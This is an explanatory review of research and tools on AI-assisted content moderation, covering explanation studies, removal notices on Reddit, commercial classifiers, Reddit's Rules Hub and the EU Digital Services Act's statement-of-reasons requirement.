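Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, tested highlights of this kind. They asked 283 people recruited online to judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hateful towards Asian people. Only half were hateful. One group saw just the tweets. Another saw the words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, and a third saw a counterfactual explanation, a version of the tweet edited slightly so that the classifier would not flag it.

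The work was less upsetting with highlights. On a scale from 6 to 30, negative feelings rose by an average of 1.7 points among participants who saw highlights and 3.4 points among those who had no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could look at the highlighted words without taking in the whole hateful sentence. Reading this way could also lead a moderator to miss context.

The highlights did little to improve the quality of decisions. Average accuracy was 47.6 percent with highlights and 46.5 percent with counterfactuals, about what guessing would achieve. The tweets were unusually hard because the researchers chose ones the classifier was least sure about. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant, but the effect size it gives is about three times what those averages imply, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. It does not report a significant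 overall effect on time.

People who saw the counterfactuals also agreed more with anti-Asian stereotypes afterwards than people who saw no explanation. Removing a hashtag was enough to get one hateful tweet past the classifier, and participants may have thought the edited version was acceptable.

So a yes-or-no classifier with highlights might make moderation less unpleasant, but the two studies provide no good evidence that it makes moderators faster. Neither compares plain highlights with labelled ones.

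### BiasX: explaining what a post implies

Marking words is less useful when a post only implies the insult. Someone who tells a woman to let one of the boys carry a heavy load uses no offensive word, but implies that women are weak. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a short written explanation of the implied stereotype would help people judge such posts.

They recruited 454 crowdworkers to act as moderators. Each one judged the same 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten that were subtly toxic, and ten harmless ones that looked toxic, for example because they contained swearing. For each post, the crowdworkers chose one of four actions, from allowing it to blocking it for everyone. Each worked under one of four conditions: no help, only the name of the group that the post targeted, a full explanation written by GPT-3.5, or a full explanation written by two of the researchers.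 For harmless posts, the full explanation gave a reason the post was acceptable.

| Help | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but looks toxic | Easy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 10.6 s |
| Target group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 14.6 s |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | about 15 s |
| Researchers' explanation | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | about 15 s |

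The researchers' explanations improved accuracy by more than seven points on both kinds of hard post and made no real difference on easy ones. They also made people more than 40 percent slower. Zhang and colleagues regard the slowdown partly as a benefit, since they wanted to stop moderators from relying on shortcuts such as looking for swear words. A platform with a long queue might show explanations only for posts likely to be hard.

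The second row of the table is the closest to a category label. One or two words naming the target group left overall accuracy unchanged but added four seconds, far longer than it takes to read them. In this condition, 56 percent of people found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41 percent of those who had full explanations. The crowdworkers may have spent the extra time trying to work out why that group was relevant. The Snapchat moderators could ignore a rule they already knew, which may be why a brief label slowed only the crowdworkers.

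GPT-3.5's explanations brought no overall gain because some of them were wrong. Only six out of ten of its explanations for the subtly toxic posts correctly treated them as toxic. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website. The researchers' explanation pointed out the slur about people marrying their relatives, while GPT-3.5's described the post as a joke about two unrelated websites. With GPT-3.5's explanation, 39.8 percent of participants judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who had no help. When GPT-3.5's explanations were right, they helped as much as the researchers' did. On a post claiming that a trans woman was really a man, accuracy rose from 39.7 percent without help to 60.2 percent with GPT-3.5's explanation and 58.1 percent with the researchers'.

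Participants had trouble noticing the difference in quality. About 77 percent of those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations agreed that these made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78 percent for the researchers' explanations. Moderators' opinion of a tool, including the 84 percent preference at Snapchat, is therefore weak evidence that it improves their decisions. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a current model's explanations might come closer to the experts', since Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 got eight of the ten subtly toxic posts right.

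### What r/AskHistorians moderators want

Explanations of hate speech don't help moderators enforce a rule against homework questions. In *Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need*, Cao, Domingo and colleagues (2023) examined how many of a community's rules the available models could cover. They chose r/Atheism, r/Movies and r/AskHistorians to represent three larger groups of subreddits, collected 41 rules from them, and sorted the rules by hand.

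A simple program that looks for fixed patterns could handle four of the rules, such as those against reposts. Of the remaining 37, only seven concerned toxicity. Cao and colleagues then searched Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for models that could detect violations of each rule. Of the 30 rules unrelated to toxicity, six had a ready-made model, 13 had a model that would need changes, and 11 had none. These 11 included rules against low-effort posts, preaching and loaded questions.

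Even among the seven toxicity rules, four needed a modified toxicity model. r/Atheism, for example, forbids harassment but allows swearing, so a standard toxicity classifier would flag many acceptable comments.

These are counts of rules, not violations. If a forum's users broke its one civility rule more often than ten of its other rules combined, a toxicity classifier would cover much more of the moderators' work than seven rules out of 37 suggests. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which rules the moderators have to enforce most often.

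They then tested two language models, GPT-4 and Llama-2, on the 23 rules of r/AskHistorians. The models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each rule, such as whether a post violated the homework policy. A volunteer moderator had picked out clear violations, usually 11 to 13 for each rule. For half of the rules, both models had a precision or recall below 70 percent. These results are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but they gave the moderators something concrete to react to.

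Eleven of the subreddit's 36 active moderators then looked at the precision and recall for each rule and decided whether they would use the model. By majority vote, both models were good enough for six rules and neither was good enough for another six. A figure of about 70 percent on both measures was usually enough, but the moderators made exceptions in both directions:

| Rule | Weakness | Would most moderators use a model? |
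|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Recall of 27% | No |
| Homework | Recall of 27% | No |
| No partial answers | Precision of 63% | No |
| Plagiarism, sensitive content, depth | Recall of 40–62% | Yes |
| No bare links or quotations | Precision of 69% | Yes |

One moderator's comments help explain the pattern. Checking for plagiarism or poor sources takes a long time, so a tool for those rules would have to be right nearly every time it flagged something. For simpler rules, such as those against jokes and clutter, the same moderator wanted a tool that caught most violations. A false alarm about a joke takes only a few seconds to check. Other moderators prioritized recall for urgent problems, including breaches of the civility rule. Two would accept a mediocre tool for any rule, since "any help is better than no help".

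This argument for naming rules differs from the one the Snapchat experiment tested. A toxicity classifier has one score and one threshold, so moderators must accept the same balance of false alarms and missed violations for every kind of post. A model with a separate score for each rule lets them choose a cautious threshold for plagiarism and a generous one for civility. But the moderators rated both precision and recall as highly important for ten of the 23 rules, and adjusting the threshold can't achieve both if the model is weak.

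At least three of the 11 moderators didn't want a model at all for the rules on basic facts, scope and sources. One explained that moderators disagree on what counts as a basic fact. Another wanted the model to explain its flags for complex rules, which fits the Snapchat moderators' preference for marked words over just the name of the rule.

The survey has limits. The moderators were reacting to numbers, and none of them used the models on a real queue. They also often disagreed with each other (their kappa was 0.34). The samples behind the numbers were tiny, and a recall of 27 percent probably means three posts out of 11. Precision would also be lower in use. In the test, roughly one post in ten broke any given rule. A model with 70 percent precision and recall there would have a precision below 20 percent on a forum where one post in a hundred breaks the rule. A moderator who accepted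 70 percent precision in the survey might quickly switch off a tool with less than 20 percent.

### When the suggested rule is wrong

Developers have since built tools that work with specific rules or kinds of violation, but they have mostly tested the models without the people who would use them. *MoMoE* (2025) combines several small models, five of which specialise in different kinds of norm violation, and adds a written explanation after each decision. The best version of these specialists had an F1 of 0.67 on 30 subreddits that were not in the training data. *MoMoE*'s effect on moderators' speed and trust is still unknown. *Venire* (2024), which refers difficult cases to a panel of moderators, was tested with participants who played new moderators of r/changemyview. They thought aloud as they decided, with recommendations from a model, whether reported comments broke Rule 2. They knew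 from the start which rule to apply, so they were detecting violations of a single rule.

Tools like these will sometimes suggest the wrong rule, and it isn't clear how often professionals would follow them. In the Snapchat study, wrong explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but half of them accompanied posts that really did violate the policy. A moderator who believed one of those explanations would still have correctly answered "violation". Only the harmless posts tested whether moderators would reject a false claim that a post broke the rules. On those posts they did as well as without any explanation, so experienced moderators are probably hard to mislead about whether a post breaks a rule. The result doesn't show whether they are equally hard to mislead about which rule it breaks.

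Less experienced people are easier to mislead. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, explanations led people to misjudge about a fifth of the tweets. The explanations were more persuasive when GPT-3 was asked why a tweet was hateful than when it was asked only for context. A tool that picks a rule and then writes a justification for it is closer to asking why a tweet is hateful. Showing people one explanation for each side seemed to reduce the risk of misleading them.

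Sekwenz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their experiment on reporting illegal posts, the closest test so far of how much people rely on a suggested rule. Each participant with AI help reported two illegal posts, one with correct help and one with help that favoured the wrong provision. People who saw a single wrong suggestion chose the right provision much less often than people who saw arguments for and against several provisions. The single suggestion was quicker when it was right, with a median of 3 minutes 24 seconds compared with 3 minutes 56 seconds.

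How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. In Mazzoni and Failla's tests, Jev named the right rule for 37.1 percent of violating comments in six large subreddits, and for 62.3 percent with precedents. Suppose that the suggestions in the reporting experiment had been right equally often, and that people had relied on them to the same extent:

| Suggestions that are right | Correct choices with a single suggestion | Correct choices with arguments for and against |
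|---|---|---|
| 37.1% | 61% | 77% |
| 62.3% | 71% | 79% |

This combines German criminal law with the rules of Reddit communities, so it is only a rough guide. It may also overstate how much the single suggestion helps. When a real model is wrong, it often suggests a rule similar to the right one, such as a rule on personal attacks instead of one on calling people paid shills, and mistakes of this kind misled the participants most.

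In every cell of the table, people do better than the model that advises them, so they were adding their own judgment. It is less clear whether either kind of help beats no help, because the paper doesn't say how often a third group of 150 people, who reported posts without AI, chose the correct provision. If unaided people were right 80 percent of the time, then at these error rates the arguments for and against would have made them slightly worse, and the single suggestion would have made them 9 to 19 points worse.

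The experiment did compare all three groups on their written reasons for why the post was illegal. Two trained raters scored these reasons for depth, overall quality, proportionality and how many of the legal elements they covered. Neither form of AI help led to reliably better reasons than no help. Everyone had to identify the legal elements in the reporting form, which may have raised the standard for people working alone. Still, the arguments for and against helped people recover from the AI's mistakes about the law but did not reliably improve how they explained their own choices.

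## Studies of removed users: what changes when people are told the reason

If the gardening forum removes the rose post, it has to decide what to tell the author. Studies of removed users often compare people who got an explanation with people who didn't, but these words can cover several different messages:

| Message | What the rose grower receives | What the forum has to know |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing | That it wants the post gone |
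| Generic notice | "Your post broke our guidelines" | That the post broke some rule |
| Named rule | "Removed under rules 2 and 6" | Which rules the post broke |
| Explanation | "You called other members idiots (rule 2) and advertised your guide outside the marketplace thread (rule 6)" | Which rules the post broke, and how |

A yes-or-no label gives a platform enough information to remove a post without telling the user, or to send a generic notice. Generic notices are common on large platforms. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), one participant complained that TikTok tells users only that their content was removed for "a Community Guidelines violation". Users can press a button to appeal, but they don't know what happens after that.

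### Later behaviour on Reddit

Researchers can compare explained and unexplained removals on Reddit because each subreddit decides whether to explain. When the main studies began, the site didn't automatically tell authors about a removal. A removed post stayed visible on the author's own profile page, so the author could easily think it was still public. Moderators could explain a removal in a comment, a private message or a short tag on the post, either themselves or with a bot.

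Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied removal explanations in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They grouped the explanations with topic modelling, which finds words that tend to occur together, and found that many taught users about the community's norms. They then used regression models to examine how explanations related to whether users posted again and whether moderators removed their later posts. Explanations were linked to lower odds of another removal, and those from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

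This was an observational study, so the difference could have other causes. Subreddits that explain removals may simply have better-behaved users. In this invented example, explanations have no effect at all:

| | Explained: users | Removed again | Unexplained: users | Removed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly subreddit | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| Unruly subreddit | 200 | 60 | 800 | 240 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 140 | 1,000 | 260 |

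Whether or not they got an explanation, 10 percent of users in the orderly subreddit and 30 percent in the unruly one have another post removed. Yet in the combined figures, explanations seem to cut repeat removals from 26 to 14 percent, because the orderly subreddit's moderators give most of the explanations.

Real subreddits differ in ways that could produce this pattern. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 communities and found that a community's size and topic were closely related to its rules. They had to adjust for both to study how rules affect members' opinions of their moderators. A subreddit that explains its removals may also write clearer rules or have more moderators.

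Comparing users within one subreddit avoids this problem, but moderators may still explain the rules to someone who seems to have made an honest mistake and silently delete a troll's post. Users who got explanations would then behave better than those who didn't, even if nobody read them.

*Balancing Acts* (Shan and Qiu, 2026) used a stronger design, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in behaviour among users who had a post removed with the change among similar users who didn't. If rule-breaking fell from 10 to 6 percent of posts in the first group and from 10 to 9 percent in the second, the estimated effect of removal would be three percentage points. The data covered about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts got more upvotes. A University of Florida article, *Removing social media posts may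 improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026), reports that these effects were stronger when users received "explanations or guidelines". It is unclear from that phrase how much a specific reason adds, since a link to the guidelines is close to a generic notice.

Removal itself can also change behaviour. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* examined 412 million Facebook comments and found that deletion reduced later rule-breaking. It used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Comments on either side of a deletion threshold are nearly alike, so if the people who posted them later behave differently, the deletion is the likely cause. The finding is encouraging for platforms that delete comments on a score alone.

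Explanations posted in public also reach people other than the user whose post was removed. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, examined 85.5 million posts from r/AskReddit and r/science. People who had seen an explanation of someone else's removal later posted more, but this does not show that they followed the rules more closely.

### Whether the removal seemed fair

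A platform may have practical reasons to want its removals to seem fair. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues surveyed 10,487 Twitter users who had broken the rules, and worked from the idea that fair rules and procedures can motivate people to follow rules voluntarily.

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed Reddit users within hours of a post's removal. Their software picked recent posts from random subreddits, checked three hours later which ones moderators had removed, and sent a survey to the users who had posted them. About 8 percent of those contacted replied, which left 907 usable responses. Of the respondents, 81 percent were men, and more than half were under 25.

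About 60 percent of respondents disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24 percent agreed. In written answers, 37 percent said they didn't understand why their post was removed. The 40 percent who reported receiving an explanation rated the removal as fairer than the others did. The difference was roughly one point on a five-point scale (standardised coefficient 0.384) after adjusting for age, education, gender and experience on Reddit. Those who reported an explanation were also more willing to post again, but only by about a quarter of a point.

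Part of the one-point difference may come from whether users were told about the removal at all. Of the 907 respondents, 379 hadn't noticed that their post was missing until the researchers wrote to them. Most of them were presumably among the 547 who reported no explanation, which means that many of the "unexplained" users had received no notice either and had just heard unwelcome news from a stranger. One respondent accepted the removal but wrote that "it's not ok that I didn't get informed", a complaint that a generic notice without a reason would have met.

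People who accept a removal may also be more likely to call a vague message an explanation. The survey didn't measure whether the removals were correct, so some users who called theirs unfair may have been right.

Of the 360 people who got an explanation, 64 percent learned something new from it. They tended to find the removal fairer than the others did (a coefficient of 0.200), but they weren't significantly more willing to post again. It made no significant difference whether the explanation came as a comment, a message or a tag, or whether users thought a person or a bot had sent it.

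Among people who had noticed the subreddit's rules, those who had read them before posting thought the removal less fair (regression coefficient −0.314), although the paper's abstract links reading the guidelines to greater perceived fairness. Those who found the rules clear thought the removal fairer (0.170) and were more willing to post again (0.223).

The written answers suggest why careful readers were angrier. Several had checked the rules, believed their post complied, and lost it anyway. Someone who already knows the rules needs to hear how the moderator applied them. In a subreddit for vaporwave, a style of music and art, a moderator told a member that a post "didn't fit the aesthetic of the sub". Even with that reason, the poster thought the post fit, and planned to post less in future.

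### Complaints from people who felt censored

Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, studied a much angrier group. They analysed 380 reports that users sent to Onlinecensorship.org between November 2015 and August 2017, mostly about Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Two of the four researchers had helped develop the site, an advocacy project that collects reports of removed posts and suspended accounts. Because people chose to report their own cases, and most felt unfairly censored, the reports are useful for learning what confuses users but can't show how common the confusion is.

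In 108 of the reports, the user wasn't sure what content had led to the action. An Australian who ran a Facebook page with many contributors learned only that something on it was "malicious or misleading content". The owner guessed that the cause was a post about authoritarianism in American politics or one about a Chinese plan for a global power grid. Facebook's support staff didn't identify the post either.

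A platform could tell users which post was flagged without identifying any rule. A binary classifier scores each post separately, so a notice could link to the one it flagged. Suzor and colleagues thought this would be fairly easy.

Other complaints were about the reason. Facebook suspended one woman for 30 days after she wrote about a car salesman who ignored her and spoke only to her sons. It referred her to its community standards, where she found no rule she had broken. Only half of the 380 users said confidently that they understood the platform's action.

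When platforms gave no convincing reason, users came up with their own. More than half of the reports included the user's theory about the platform's motives, and about a quarter alleged political bias. Whom users blamed varied with their politics. One blamed young left-wing staff, and another blamed a male moderator hostile to feminists. Naming the rule might have dispelled some of these theories, though users who think the moderators are biased may not believe the reason they give.

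Suzor and colleagues recommend that notices identify the content, the rule, and the people or software behind the decision. They think naming the rule is enough in some cases, but that others need a fuller explanation. A user suspended for a homophobic insult knew which words Facebook objected to, but considered them an opinion like any other. Citing "hate speech" alone would probably not have changed that user's mind.

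### Generic notices, named rules and longer messages

For binary classifiers, the most important comparison is between a generic notice and a specific reason. *Common Sense or Censorship*, by Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2023), examined how the type of message affects people's views of a deletion. *Who, Why, and How*, by Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), summarises the result as showing that sending users to generic guidelines made moderation seem less fair, while transparent explanations increased trust. This supports giving a reason, but it concerns opinions and doesn't show whether people break fewer rules afterwards.

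Zhou and colleagues looked at behaviour themselves, in 11.8 million explained removals on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Because every user in the data had received an explanation, the study can't show whether explaining is better than silence. It can show which kinds of message went with better behaviour later. It measured three outcomes:

- self-censorship, an unusually large drop in posting
- resistance, an unusually high rate of further removals
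- compliance, which means neither of these

Users showed more resistance to longer, more elaborate messages and less to messages with more causal reasoning. A short reason may therefore work better than a long extract from the policy. The link between length and resistance was more than four times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for problems with the user's account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people push back because a long justification makes them feel that the moderator is treating the matter as serious.

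It is also possible that moderators write at length to people who are already causing trouble. The study can't rule this out. Most users in the study had no further removals, so differences in resistance come from a small minority.

Only about 1 percent of these messages concerned harmful or illegal content. About half told users that their account was too new, unverified or short of karma, the points that Reddit users earn from votes. Someone whose account is too new can comply by waiting, whereas a person who insults others has to change how they write. Compliance averaged 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful content, compared with 0.88 for formatting errors.

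These results don't separate the effect of naming a rule from the effect of explaining how the post broke it. "Removed under rule 6" and "Removed because your profile link advertises a paid guide" are both short, and both would count as explained removals. To test the difference, a forum could randomly assign users whose posts broke the same rule to one message or the other, then have moderators who don't know who got which message judge their later posts.

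### Helping people evade the rules

Some people break rules on purpose, and telling them why a post was removed may help them avoid removal next time. In the Reddit survey, one self-described troll hoped that a "disgusting" post would get funny reactions before it was removed. Such a user might want to learn the rules only to get around them. Jhaver and colleagues cite their earlier research, which warned that full openness about how moderation works lets bad actors write undesirable posts that escape removal.

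Some platforms defend against spam with shadowbans, which hide a user's posts without telling the user. A spammer who doesn't know about the ban may keep posting to nobody instead of opening a new account. But the secrecy also harms other users. Seventeen people who wrote to Onlinecensorship.org suspected a shadowban or some other undisclosed restriction, and they had no easy way to check. Platforms also can't always keep restrictions secret, because EU law requires them to give reasons.

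The fall in later removals could mean that explanations taught users to be polite or that they taught users to disguise their insults, since moderators would remove fewer posts in either case. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier research left this question open. Shan and Qiu found a rise in upvotes, which fits politeness better than disguise. A disguised insult isn't obviously more popular than a plain one, though it might be in a community that enjoys insults.

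How much a notice helps evaders depends on what it reveals. The forum's rules are already public, so a troll learns almost nothing new from a notice that cites "rule 2". But if the notice highlights "idiot" as the word that triggered the software, the troll can write "1diot" next time. The risk of evasion is therefore a better reason to hide how software detects violations than to withhold the rule. It counts against Suzor and colleagues' recommendation that platforms tell users how they found the content.

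### The moderators' time

Giving reasons also takes work, often by volunteers. If each explanation takes two minutes, a moderator who removes 100 posts a day will spend more than three hours writing them. *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion of the 2019 removal study among users of the forum software Discourse, includes one forum operator's complaint about this work. The operator's staff edited personal attacks out of posts themselves, since asking the posters to do it would have meant writing to each one, making a note, checking later and often writing again.

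Another participant suggested that moderators choose a reason from a menu. Discourse already told users whether others had flagged their post as off-topic, inappropriate or spam, but the participant thought "inappropriate" was too vague to help anyone fix a post. A menu of the forum's own rules would be more useful and take no longer to use.

Bots sent 86 percent of the explanations that Zhou and colleagues studied, and users moderated by bots were more likely to comply than those moderated by humans. This held within each type of violation, though bots and people may still have handled different cases. Together with the finding that human explanations had no significant advantage in reducing later removals, this suggests that moderators don't need to write each message by hand.

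A bot that acts on a simple condition, such as an account being less than a week old, can explain its removals easily and with certainty. A toxicity classifier gives no such reason, and a model that names rules is often wrong, as GPT-5.2 was for more than half of the violating comments in PluRule. Automating the notices would save time, but many could give the wrong reason. If a bot cited only rule 2 for the rose post, the grower could remove the insult as advised and post the advertisement again.

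## What deployed systems and the law record about the rule broken

The gardening forum can name rules 2 and 6 in its notice only if a moderator or a program has recorded them. Most moderation tools available in 2026 return more detail than "toxic", but the added detail is usually a category chosen by the tool's maker. But under EU law, a platform should tell the rose grower which of its own rules the post broke, and why.

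### What current tools return

Perspective returns only the scores that a site requests. Google's guide mentions experimental scores, including SPAM and ATTACK_ON_COMMENTER. These match the forum's rules more closely than the main toxicity score, since rule 6 is about advertising and rule 2 protects other members. The ordinary insult score is broader and, according to the documentation of the *perspective package*, covers negative comments about any person or group.

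Sites that use Perspective now have to replace it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service for developers, gives a score and a yes-or-no answer for each of 13 categories, none of which covers advertising. Several categories come in pairs, such as harassment and threatening harassment, so the output can separate an insult from a threat.

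Hive, a company that sells moderation software, goes further in grading severity. Its *Text Moderation* describes a model with separate outputs for subjects such as sexual content, hate and violence. Many of them grade a message from 0 to 3. Others, including spam and promotions, give only 0 or 3, where 3 means the content is present, however mild. The promotions output might flag the rose grower's pruning guide. A message that gets a 0 for one subject can still be flagged for another. For example, "fuck" used as an insult gets a 0 for sexual content but counts as profanity or bullying.

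Even labels this detailed can group very different posts. Level 2 for violence includes threats of self-harm, calls for someone else to burn down a court building, and calls for a government to use serious violence. A moderator who sees only "violence, level 2" doesn't know whether to get help for the person posting or remove a political post. Level 2 for hate includes messages that criticise a slur, if they contain the word. A platform that automatically cited its hate speech rule at this level would accuse some people of hate speech when they were objecting to it. Hive advises customers to read the descriptions before choosing which classes and levels to act on.

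Two openly available models can apply a policy that the developer writes. One is Meta's Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues introduced in *Llama Guard* (2023). It receives the text and a numbered list of forbidden categories, and a developer can replace Meta's list with another. It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the numbers of the categories that the text violates. The first word is a binary label, and a developer who needs a score can use the probability of "unsafe" and discard the category numbers.

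OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, has no fixed list of rules. The developer supplies a policy and chooses the form of the answer, which could be a 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or that number with a reason. The model also produces its reasoning. OpenAI warned at the release that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could do better on complex risks, and that the new model was slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives.

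| Tool | What it returns | Who writes the list |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | A score for each category requested | Jigsaw |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | One overall flag, and an answer and score for each of 13 categories | OpenAI |
| Hive | A level for each class | Hive |
| Llama Guard | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category numbers | Meta, unless the developer replaces it |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The answer that the policy prompt asks for, with reasoning | The developer |

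Only the last two could return "rule 6" for the rose post, and only if the forum gave them its rules. They could also return the wrong rule number, as GPT-5.2 did for the comment about Dell.

### One flag on top of many scores

OpenAI's endpoint also returns a field called "flagged", which is true if any of the 13 categories is. It is the easiest part of the output to use, since a developer can write "if flagged, remove" in one line. These invented scores show what that line ignores:

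| Post | Harassment | Threatening harassment | Intent to self-harm | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Yes |
| A threat to a named user | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.01 | Yes |
| A message from someone in crisis | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 | Yes |

The model distinguishes the three posts, but a site that stores only the last column has a binary classifier. If the author of the second post appeals a month later, the reviewer will have no record that the software detected a threat. Storing only the highest score is not much better, because the threat would then be recorded as harassment.

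Combining categories into one flag also combines their false alarms. Suppose each of 13 categories wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless posts. If the errors were independent, the overall flag would wrongly mark about 12 percent of harmless posts (1 − 0.99¹³). In practice the categories will often make mistakes on the same posts, so the figure would fall somewhere between 1 and 12 percent. A site that has the separate scores can find the category causing the trouble and raise its threshold, which it can't do with only the flag.

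### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit is testing Rules Hub, a system announced in August 2026 that starts from each community's own rules. It uses large language models to judge whether a post or comment goes against the intent of a rule. Automod, the older tool, mostly looks for words and patterns that moderators have specified, which is how the word "entrenched" once led to a removal under a ban on transgender topics.

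According to Reddit's description, quoted by Social Media Today, moderators choose which rules the software should enforce and what happens when a post triggers one. The software can send the post to the moderators' queue, remove it, or filter it, which on Reddit means hiding it until a moderator has looked at it. On the gardening forum, a moderator might have the software send suspected insults to the queue, since judging them depends on context, and filter advertisements.

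Each rule in Rules Hub has its own switch, so every match comes with the rule's name. In this respect, Rules Hub is similar to the set of yes-or-no classifiers described earlier, one for each rule. Horne (2026) reports in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* that moderators can read logs to see why Rules Hub acted and can try a rule on older posts before turning it on.

Such a trial helps find gross errors but gives little information about rare ones. If a moderator tries a rule on 50 acceptable posts and sees no false alarms, the rule's true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6 percent. On a forum with 1,000 acceptable posts a day, that would mean up to 60 false alarms.

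Reddit tested the system with moderators from more than 700 communities before the announcement. It then gave access to newly created communities, and in September extended it to other communities without an Automod configuration and to moderators who had signed up for early access. Starting with new communities limits the damage from errors, but these communities have few past decisions to compare with the software's.

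Horne reports that Reddit doesn't consider Rules Hub ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) adds that Rules Hub and two newer tools are eventually meant to take over Automod's enforcement work, but not its other functions. Scott, in *Reddit mods*, a newsletter item, quotes one moderator who found that Rules Hub could enforce only two of a subreddit's eight rules, and a Reddit vice president who said that it was "not even close" to replacing Automod. The count is from one moderator and a secondhand source, but it fits Reddit's September changelog, in which Reddit said that a better model would let Rules Hub cover some rules it could not support before. Some rules that had been switched off might therefore become active, and Reddit promised to contact the affected communities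 first.

### What Reddit has published about accuracy

None of these announcements includes an accuracy figure for Rules Hub. The changelogs collected in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026) mention "improvements to model performance" but give no precision or recall, either for detecting a violation or for matching it to the correct rule. If moderators recorded which rule they thought each flagged post broke, Reddit could use the logs to count how often the software had named the same one.

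Reddit has published figures for a different system, the software that enforces its sitewide policies on hate and violence. In July 2026 it said that enforcement actions had risen by more than 200 percent, and that false positives and users' exposure to potentially harmful content had each fallen by more than 40 percent. The average time from detection to enforcement was under five seconds.

The figure for false positives is hard to interpret because Reddit didn't say how many there had been, or whether it meant their number or their share. Suppose the old system took 1,000 actions and 200 of them were mistakes. The new one takes 3,000:

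| What fell by 40 percent | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
|---|---|---|
| The number of mistakes | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 120 of 3,000 (4%) |
| The share of actions that were mistakes | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 360 of 3,000 (12%) |

Reddit put the claim under the heading "Higher Precision", which suggests the second reading. On that reading, each action is more reliable, but more people are wrongly punished than before. On either reading, the figure covers only legitimate content that Reddit removed, so it doesn't count a violent threat removed as hate speech.

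### The reasons Reddit gives to users

Reddit describes the Rules Hub logs as a tool for moderators. Its August and September changelogs don't cover what the author of a removed post is told, even though the software has matched the post to a rule and could include that rule in a message to the author.

Reddit also checks unfinished posts and shows users which rule they might be about to break, according to PhoneArena. A mistaken warning does little harm. The rose grower could ignore it or delete the line about the pruning guide, and no moderator would need to write a notice or hear an appeal.

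In March 2026, Reddit introduced AI-suggested removal reasons. When a moderator removes something, the software compares the content with the community's existing list of reasons and suggests some of them. Reddit said this would mainly help communities with very long lists. PiunikaWeb reports that moderators were divided. One popular comment called the suggestions "AI crap I have to scroll past", and the strongest complaints came from people who moderate on their phones, where the suggestions take up much of the screen.

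That complaint is about clutter, and Reddit has not shown whether the suggestions are right or save time. Rule text didn't save the Snapchat moderators time, but they weren't choosing a reason from a list. A moderator with eight reasons to choose from can probably find the right one faster than they can read and check a suggestion, but suggestions might help a moderator with 60.

Many removals still come without a reason. In October 2026 Reddit began testing automatic notifications for authors whose posts a moderator has removed manually without giving a reason. The test excludes comments, anything Automod removed, and communities that are not safe for work. The notification links to the post but does not say why it was removed, so it would help people who hadn't noticed that their posts were missing, but not those who wanted to know what they had done wrong.

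When Reddit removes content from an automated account for spam, visitors to the post may now see that it broke Reddit's Rule 8, which covers such accounts, instead of only "Removed by Reddit". According to Releasebot's copy of the September changelog, the company is starting with a small set of clear violations and will add others as it checks the results.

### Article 17, element by element

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't leave this choice to the platform. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The requirement covers removing or demoting posts and suspending accounts or payments. It applies only if the service has the user's electronic contact details, and it doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content posted in high volume. One line about a £5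 pruning guide is unlikely to fall under that exception.

Suppose that the gardening forum is subject to the law, and that its software deleted the rose post with no other information than the label "toxic":

| What the statement must contain | Can the forum provide it from the label? |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long | Yes. The forum knows what it did. |
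| The facts and circumstances behind the decision, including whether it followed a user's report | Partly. It can identify the post and say that software flagged it. |
| Any use of automated means in detecting the content or taking the decision | Yes. |
| For illegal content, the legal ground and why the content is illegal on that ground | No. |
| For a breach of the terms, the contractual ground and why the content is incompatible with it | No. |
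| How the user can seek redress | Yes. The same text will do for every post. |

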